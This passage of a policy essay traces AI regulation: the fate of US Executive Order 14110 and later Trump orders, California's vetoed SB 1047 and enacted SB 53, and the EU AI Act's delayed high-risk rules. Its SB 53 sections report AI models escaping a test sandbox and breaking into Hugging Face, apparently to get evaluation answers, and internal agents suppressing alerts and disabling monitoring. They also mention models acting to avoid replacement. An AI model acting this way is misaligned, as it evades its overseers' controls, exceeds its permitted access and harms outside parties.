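The conflict of interest deserved disclosure, but the order would have been an odd way to protect incumbents. Alstott said that 10^26 operations was several times more than any existing system had used, so the duties would have applied first to the richest developers and not to small ones. They might have deterred a challenger later. The funding still did political damage, because it let opponents describe a reporting duty about weapons and cyberattacks as the work of a billionaire's network. Cruz spent much of his letter on his fear that federal "safety" standards would lead to censorship, and hardly any of it disputing that the government should know about dangerous models.

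### The revocation and the race argument

Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden issued it. The Republican platform had promised this six months earlier. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, a copy of part of the US Code, cites item (ggg) of a longer order as the source of the revocation, the 59th item in a list of cancellations.

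Order 14179 followed on 23 January. The White House complained that Biden's order had burdened companies and held back innovation, and it wanted AI systems free of "ideological bias". The new order required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one and to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). Officials had to suspend, revise or cancel only what conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI, so a good deal could survive. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the order more broadly, as an instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures on advanced models.

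*Winning the Race*, the action plan published in July 2025, says that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must remove unnecessary regulatory barriers. This is the race argument, the claim that restraint by one country hands the lead to a rival. It rests on the assumptions that leadership in AI brings lasting economic and military advantages, that China is close enough behind to take the lead, and that American rules slow American companies without slowing Chinese ones. If all of this is true, a safety rule gives away part of the lead and the dangerous model still gets built, under a government that Americans trust less.

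The size of the delay matters a great deal. Order 14110 required a handful of companies to file paperwork. Even a compulsory 30-day wait before release would shorten a country's hypothetical six-month lead by at most a sixth, and probably less, since developers can train their next model while they wait. Chinese companies have also had to register public chatbots with a regulator since 2023, though mainly so that it can control the chatbots' output.

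Some rules also protect the lead. Alstott wanted security requirements because a rival that steals a trained model catches up without having to train one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* warned that most leading developers could not yet defend themselves against the most capable foreign governments. It welcomed the plan's call for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies, and added that private developers needed such protection too. A company in a hurry has reason to spend too little on security, because the whole country shares the loss if a model is stolen. Someone who takes the race seriously should therefore want such rules more than a company does.

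A third reply is that the country that wins the AI race may be the first one harmed, because a lead over China gives no protection from a model its own developers cannot control. How much weight this deserves depends on how likely such a failure is, which is also what the advocates and their critics disagree about.

The race argument is stronger against slow or expensive rules, such as a licence that takes a year to obtain. It also has force where a rival will soon have the same capability anyway. Klare quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, who thinks China may be closer to its own version of Anthropic's Mythos than many US policymakers hope. If so, keeping the American model from the public gives defenders only a limited time to repair their software, though that can still be worth having.

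### What the revocation left in place

Many of the order's deadlines fell within the 448 days it was in force, and revoking it did not by itself undo finished work. On the order's first anniversary, the White House claimed that agencies had completed more than a hundred tasks on time, though it was assessing its own administration. NIST had published a guide to managing the risks of generative AI and another on developing such systems securely, and the Treasury had reported on AI and cybersecurity in banking. These documents were advice, so they contained no requirements for a new president to repeal. Trump's action plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main risk framework, but it didn't tell NIST to scrap the framework.

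The compulsory reporting fared worst. In January 2024 the White House said that Commerce had begun to use the Defense Production Act to demand information from developers. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation that would have required the reports every quarter, but it never finalized the rule. A separate proposal, on identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, was never finalized either. The duties closest to Alstott's testimony therefore disappeared almost completely.

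The rules for the government's own use of AI lasted better. In March 2024 the budget office had told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, list their uses of AI, and apply safeguards where a system affected people's rights or safety. Order 14179 required the office to revise this guidance, and it issued a replacement in April 2025. The replacement emphasizes speed more and drops much of the language about equity. It keeps the chief AI officers and the lists, and agencies must still test "high-impact" systems and assess their effects before using them.

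The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation under a new name. Commerce set it up inside NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models and develop testing methods. Biden's order gave tasks to NIST but did not create the institute, although *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) describes it as established in the order, and many people thought of it that way. NIST has its own legal basis, including duties on AI standards that Congress enacted in 2020, so the institute could continue without the order. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A month later, the action plan assigned it to evaluate leading models for national security risks, which is close to what it had already been doing.

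### Why one signature was enough

A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order by signing a new one. Removing a final regulation takes longer because the agency must normally publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. Repealing a statute requires the approval of both houses of Congress and usually the president.

Commerce could have made the reporting duty harder to revoke by finishing its regulation, but only if it had acted much sooner. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can cancel regulations from the last months of the previous one by simple majority. In early 2025, this covered rules issued since about the beginning of August 2024, and Commerce did not publish its proposal until September. Republicans held both houses and the presidency, so a rule finished that winter might have been cancelled before summer.

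In an April 2024 paper that Cruz's letter quotes with disapproval, RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and recommended that Congress consider something more permanent. Congress probably could not have passed a broad law in 2023. Republicans controlled the House and Democrats controlled the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes. The House had no speaker for three weeks in October and elected one only five days before Biden signed the order. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed a licensing system for advanced models, but it did not come close to passing.

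A narrow law had better prospects. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST urging care over the new institute's research funding. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to establish the institute in law, but Congress never passed it. The bill would have protected the institute, the part of Biden's programme that survived anyway. For compulsory reporting, the realistic choice in 2023 was probably between a fragile order and no rule.

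### The administration's return to testing

In spring 2026, as Mythos caused alarm about cyberattacks, the Trump administration began to reconsider government testing. Encode, an advocacy group, noted reports in the *New York Times* and Politico of a planned order that would require government testing and approval of AI models before release. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said that models might have to be proven safe first, "just like an FDA drug".

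Trump was due to sign a draft AI executive order on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, by the lobbying firm BGR, 2026). *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as unwilling to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", so the race argument evidently still appealed to him. Twelve days later he privately signed a weaker version.

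The signed order asks developers to give the government voluntary access to the most capable models for a cybersecurity review. This access would last up to 30 days before the models are released to "other trusted partners", according to CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. The National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before deployment, but that description overlooks the renamed institute. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order also expressly disclaims any power to require licences or permits.

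Trump's order is weaker than Biden's because companies can decline to take part. It goes further in one respect, since government experts would get the model itself and not only a report on the company's own tests. Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order, but they promoted Trump's. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told members that agencies would rapidly develop evaluation frameworks for advanced AI.

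Klare attributes the change to evidence of models escaping their developers' restrictions, to Mythos, and to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center reports that a federal judge concluded the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. It also reports that Commerce restricted Fable 5, another Anthropic model. The administration disclaims licensing, but it can evidently still put heavy pressure on a developer. Without a published rule, developers have little way to know in advance what will trigger that pressure.

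On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump issued another executive order the same day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the vice-president and the Treasury Secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

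Officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum standards for internal controls, and would "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance. No law obliges them to do this. The Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January, but to replace the accord with a statute they would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of each house.

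### Applying the four tests

Order 14110 passes the first test because it contains something specific from the research. Alstott's testimony and the order both include a threshold of 10^26 operations and a reporting requirement for large computing clusters. Where the number came from is a separate question about the history of compute thresholds. The order also easily passes the second test, which requires a named carrier, someone who brought the research into policy. Alstott and his colleagues were the likely drafters, and Buchanan, by then the White House's special adviser on AI, received their work.

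The third test is less clear. The testimony came 41 days before the signing, but White House staff must have started work on such a long order well before then. If RAND was already sending them drafts, the testimony may describe provisions that the witness had helped to write. No public document shows when the threshold first appeared in a draft.

Much of the testing agenda would probably have arrived without RAND. Seven leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts. NIST had published its risk framework that January, and Britain announced an AI safety institute in the same week as Biden's order. The case that RAND made a difference is stronger for the compulsory reports on computing clusters and very large training runs, which were in neither the companies' promises nor NIST's framework.

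RAND had less influence on the parts of the order that remain, because the provisions it most clearly influenced have lapsed. The main exception is DNA screening, which Trump's action plan would make a condition of federal research funding, but that idea was already old when Alstott proposed it.

As far as public evidence shows, outside groups had little to do with starting the June 2026 order. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances* says the group sent the White House guidance on which models to cover and how to stop companies gaming the tests. It did so after news of the order had broken, so it could have improved the details but did not supply the idea. The order's wording is better evidence of earlier influence. The order applies to "covered frontier models", and AI governance papers had helped to spread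 the term "frontier model" in 2023.

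## California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and the law that followed

AI governance researchers made more progress in California than in Washington. In August 2024, both houses of the state legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most capable models. As a statute, it would have been harder to undo than Biden's executive order, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades.

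Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Between the veto and the signing, a group of academics wrote a report for Newsom on how to regulate advanced AI models. Either the report revived the effort to regulate them, or it lent respectability to a law that was weak enough for industry to accept.

### What SB 1047 would have required

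SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers to have a safety protocol before training began, including protection against theft and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, developers would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as weapons that cause mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

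According to the bill's official digest, as reproduced by LegiPlex, SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and to show the state's Attorney General the unredacted report on request. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model, much as Alstott had proposed to the US Senate. A new Board of Frontier Models would have set standards for the audits and updated the definition of a covered model.

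Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent risk to public safety would have faced a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that only just met the bill's cost threshold, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages or a court order to stop the conduct.

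### The fight over the bill

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047, which in California means that they helped to develop and promote the bill. In their joint statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they promised further work on AI safety legislation. The Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, so researchers had a direct route into drafting this bill. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, among the bill's backers. Elon Musk also supported it.

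OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for amendments, then told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recalls that eight of California's members of Congress intervened, which he calls unusual for a state bill. All eight were Democrats, like Newsom, and asked him to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it separately.

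It is hard to say how much the opponents spent. California requires companies to disclose their total lobbying costs each quarter and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill. The disclosures also leave out much of what an investor can do, such as organising start-up founders to sign a letter.

The effect on the bill's text is easier to see. In August 2024 Wiener replaced a proposed regulatory agency with the smaller Board of Frontier Models, dropped criminal penalties for false statements, and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care". Anthropic had requested several of these changes. The bill that reached Newsom was therefore already a compromise, but most of the industry still opposed it. After the veto, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom and said the bill would have "stifled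 AI innovation".

### Newsom's reasons and the bill's text

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He was right about the bill's scope, although the Board could have changed it by regulation. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, is no broader. It has the same computing threshold, and its fullest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. If small dangerous models had been his main worry, he would have had more reason to veto SB 53 than SB 1047.

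Newsom also complained that SB 1047 took no account of where a system was used, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He was right that the duties attached to the model and not to its use. However, the developer had to guard only against critical harms, and a business that used the model to sort its email would have had no duties. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is also dangerous whether a hospital or a games company has licensed it. The duties in SB 53 don't depend on where a model is used either.

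SB 1047 was more adaptable than SB 53, although the veto message criticized it for lacking adaptability. SB 1047 would have let a board update the law's scope as technology changed, whereas SB 53 only requires a state department to send the legislature recommendations once a year.

Newsom's remaining argument was that a state law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that there must be "severe consequences for bad actors". He did not claim that California should leave regulation to the federal government.

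These reasons only loosely explain why Newsom vetoed the first bill, and they explain even less well why he signed the second. Twelve days before the veto, he told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect, especially on developers who publish their models for anyone to use. That worry explains both decisions better, because the bills differ most in their costs to industry. He may also have changed his mind. The report he commissioned treated computing thresholds as a workable default, provided that lawmakers could revise them.

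### How much evidence a law needs

Researchers were already arguing about demands like Newsom's. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that a high standard of proof biases policy. AI developers hold much of the relevant evidence and decide what to publish. New or hard-to-measure harms also leave less evidence than familiar ones, so a government that waits for proof will systematically neglect those harms. Tobacco companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades, and Casper and his co-authors fear that AI companies could do the same.

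They argue that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and list 15 measures that would help, such as registering models, assessing them independently and reporting incidents. A legislature can pass these measures without believing that AI is catastrophically dangerous, since their purpose is to find out whether it is.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, including all three leaders of the group that Newsom convened, defend evidence-based policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). But they also say that policy should generate evidence, through testing models before release, more disclosure of companies' safety practices, monitoring for harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who probe the models.

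The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. The harder disagreement is about rules that restrict developers while evidence is limited. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report, a survey by nearly 100 experts, on this "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove unnecessary but waiting may leave society unprepared.

Legislators could address the dilemma by requiring less evidence for rules that would do little harm if they proved unnecessary. An unnecessary audit takes some money and staff time from a large developer, and a legislature can repeal the requirement later. An unnecessary ban on releasing a model does the developer far more harm, and harms its customers too. On this reasoning, SB 1047's audits and incident reports needed much less evidence in 2024 than its ban on unsafe releases. Audits would also have produced evidence,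 so a governor who wanted more of it should have wanted to keep them.

### The report and the second bill

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the working group. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 that August, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company, World Labs, so supporters of the bill had some reason to expect the group's report to suit industry.

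The final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June 2025, endorsed no bill but recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection under the slogan "trust but verify". It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew about the dangers of smoking long before they admitted them. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes the report's finding that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the March draft.

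SB 53 started in early 2025 as a short bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the transparency duties in July, about three weeks after the report. The table compares the results.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Working group's report (June 2025) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Adopt one before training, with reasonable measures against critical harm | Disclose how the company assesses and reduces risks | Publish a framework of the company's own design and follow it |
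| Testing | Assess the model before release; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Disclose risk assessments; let outsiders evaluate models | Publish summaries of assessments made under the framework; no bar on release |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the system down fully | Nothing comparable | None |
| Audits | Every year from 2026, by an independent auditor | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | None; the company says how far it used outside evaluators |
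| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raised the risk of critical harm | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; most kinds count only if they cause harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who report violations | Consider protecting reports of dangers that break no law | Protection for employees who work on safety risks; contractors excluded |
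| Liability | Attorney General could sue over serious harm or an imminent threat | No new rule proposed | No new liability for harm |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeat offences | No figure proposed | Up to $1 million per violation |

The report's influence is clearest in the disclosure duties that SB 53 kept from SB 1047. SB 53 dropped the duties to act, so no developer has to withhold a dangerous model or be able to shut one down. For the smallest company subject to the full duties, the maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue.

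The report was not responsible for all of this. In July the bill still required independent audits from 2030 and set a maximum fine of $10 million. The Assembly committee lists more than a dozen changes that Wiener then made "to address opposition concerns". He removed the audits, cut the maximum fine to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. The committee noted that the audits had matched the report's emphasis on independent evaluation. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, likewise describes the law as weakened by lobbying.

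Both sides cited the report. Anthropic backed SB 53 and told legislators that the bill put the report's principle of "trust but verify" into practice. Three trade associations that wanted further changes quoted the report's warning that thresholds based on a company's size miss small companies that build dangerous models. They also used its caution about publishing security weaknesses to argue for fewer disclosures. The associations had a point about company size, since the final bill used such a threshold. But they quoted none of the report's recommendations for outside evaluation.

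### Rescue or cover

The argument that research saved the legislative effort rests mainly on Newsom's decision to sign SB 53, which the Senate had passed 37–0. Newsom had asked for the report, chosen its leaders and promised to work on legislation, so he would have found it hard to reject a bill that followed the report's main recommendations. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says that the law "builds on recommendations" from the report and includes a statement of support from the three leaders of the group that wrote it. The report also shifted the debate from whether to regulate to what companies should disclose, which many companies found easier to accept.

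The opposing argument rests on the points where the report and the industry disagreed. The report recommended independent evaluation, but the industry opposed compulsory audits and the legislature dropped them. The report also recommended incident reporting to build up evidence, and the legislature kept that duty but narrowed it until it covered very little. A sceptic can conclude that the industry and Newsom accepted the bill because it was weak, and that the report gave it scientific respectability.

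Both accounts can be true. The report probably made California more likely to pass a law at all, and pushed that law towards disclosure, but industry opposition did more to determine how demanding the disclosure would be. Even if the report served as "cover", it could still have mattered. A governor who wants to sign a bill but fears the industry's reaction needs cover, and without it California might have had a second veto.

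SB 53, the milder bill, also met resistance. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which was one of the bill's sponsors, said OpenAI had served him at home with a subpoena for his communications about the bill, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk at the time, and Calvin believed the company was using the case as a pretext to intimidate critics.

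### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first public allegation of a violation came within six weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the group had misread it, because the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but no enforcement over this complaint has become public.

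As the complaint shows, a company that breaks its own safety policy now risks a fine, whereas before 2026 it risked only embarrassment. But the company writes the policy, so vague wording helps its defence. It may also change the policy if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summed up the duty as choosing a voluntary plan and being honest about it.

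SB 53 faced a much bigger test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models exploited an unknown flaw, got out, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the evaluation. State officials said SB 53 did not require a report, according to Pho.

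The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer to get round controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

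The break-in killed and injured nobody, which rules out the theft and loss-of-control categories, and no one has estimated the damage at close to $1 billion. It is less clear whether the deception category applies. KQED reads the law's exception for safety tests as covering OpenAI's testing, but the exception applies to tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Even without the exception, the state would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that this increased catastrophic risk.

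A late amendment to SB 53 had limited certain kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. Without that change, OpenAI might have had to report the break-in. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because its definition included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Wiener defended SB 53 as a strong law soon after the attack, but by September he was saying Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

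The harm requirement also defeats much of the purpose of collecting evidence. The state says OpenAI has told it of losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Suppose each such event has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe (an invented figure). The chance that all 80 end harmlessly is then about 92%. If they do, a rule that covers only harmful events produces no reports. A rule that also covered near misses would produce 80 reports, and officials could look for a common cause before anyone got hurt.

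Nobody outside the state government knows how many reports SB 53 has produced. The reports are exempt from public records requests, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. The first anonymised summary is due by 1 January 2027.

### The lawsuit and the calls for a stronger law

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53 and extend it to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company's request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents and signed two bills on AI safeguards. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which would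 have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

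The suit does not appear to rest on SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's general law on unfair competition and one for public nuisance. Unfair competition can include breaking other laws, so SB 53 may still come into the case. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 400 violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum fine under SB 53. The state is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek court orders and damages under a law written for AI. Opponents of both bills could fairly reply that the suit shows general law was enough, though their argument will be stronger if the state wins.

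The complaint also relies on OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this outside a test, it is closer to the deception SB 53 covers than the Hugging Face attack was. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report.

### Tracing the influence on SB 53

The report's influence on SB 53 is easier to document than RAND's influence on Biden's order. In a public document, the Assembly committee went through the bill topic by topic and quoted the report's recommendation behind each part. One distinctive feature the bill shares with the report's proposals is a reporting channel that developers must use and members of the public may use. The committee also used technical research to explain why the bill was needed. It described a classroom exercise in which chatbots helped students identify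 four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and experiments in which models acted to avoid being replaced. Weiss thought research was most commonly used this way, to help officials understand a problem.

The dates weaken the case that the report originated much of SB 53. SB 1047 already included safety protocols, incident reporting and whistleblower protections in 2024. The two bills also had the same sponsors, except that the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund for SB 53. Several developers were publishing safety policies before either bill, and Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other companies already did. For those companies, the law adds value by making it harder to quietly abandon the practice.

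A similar bill would probably have reached Newsom without the report. New York's legislature passed one, the RAISE Act, five days before the final report came out. It required incident reports within 72 hours and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The report's most plausible effect was to make Newsom more likely to sign. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act only after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53, with much lower fines. The report may therefore have helped California get a law and indirectly weakened New York's.

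## The European Union's AI Act and the delay of its high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is much broader than California's law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Sceptics point out that the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for general-purpose models began on time, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can now fine companies that break them.

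### The Act's two halves

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement or border control. A system is also high-risk if it is part of a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, a lift or a toy. Developers of these systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records, allow for human oversight, and show before sale that the system is accurate and secure. Most expected to meet these requirements by following official European technical standards, because the law presumes that a company following them complies.

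A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and other companies build it into their own products. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act identifies mainly by a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, must also test them, keep them secure, report serious incidents and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms the Commission has in mind, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

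These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until a year later. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products.

### How the clock stopped

In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause. On 3 July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on both halves of the Act. A Commission spokesperson replied the next day that there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, asked for a pause on the high-risk rules alone. On 19 November the Commission proposed such a pause in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law.

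The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start some months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or on set final dates if they were not ready in time. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, accepted the delay but had the duties start on those final dates in every case. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, since the start no longer depends on the standards.

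Parliament and the Council also undid some of the Commission's smaller cuts. The Commission had proposed to drop companies' duty to ensure their staff understand AI, but the final law keeps a softer duty to support training. Legislators also restored the rule that companies may process sensitive personal data to look for bias only when "strictly" necessary (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

Parliament added a ban that the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant for this, or if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. In January 2026, while Parliament was working on the Omnibus, the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool. The Omnibus had to pass before August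 to be of any use, so it gave Parliament a must-pass bill to add the ban to, which is what Green-Lowe looks for in the annual US defence bill.

Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators failed to reach an agreement expected in late April because they disagreed about the product laws in Annex I. They reached one in May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

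The table draws on Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
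| High-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027 | Outside the Act's direct duties; similar ones due under machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| At least one supervised test environment ("sandbox") per country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
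| Fines for general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay will have effects after 2027 because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt from them until its maker significantly changes the design. Until then, the maker can keep selling new copies. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and significantly redesigns it four years later could therefore sell the original version until late 2031 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original dates, only tools launched before August 2026 would have had this exemption.

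### Competing explanations for the delay

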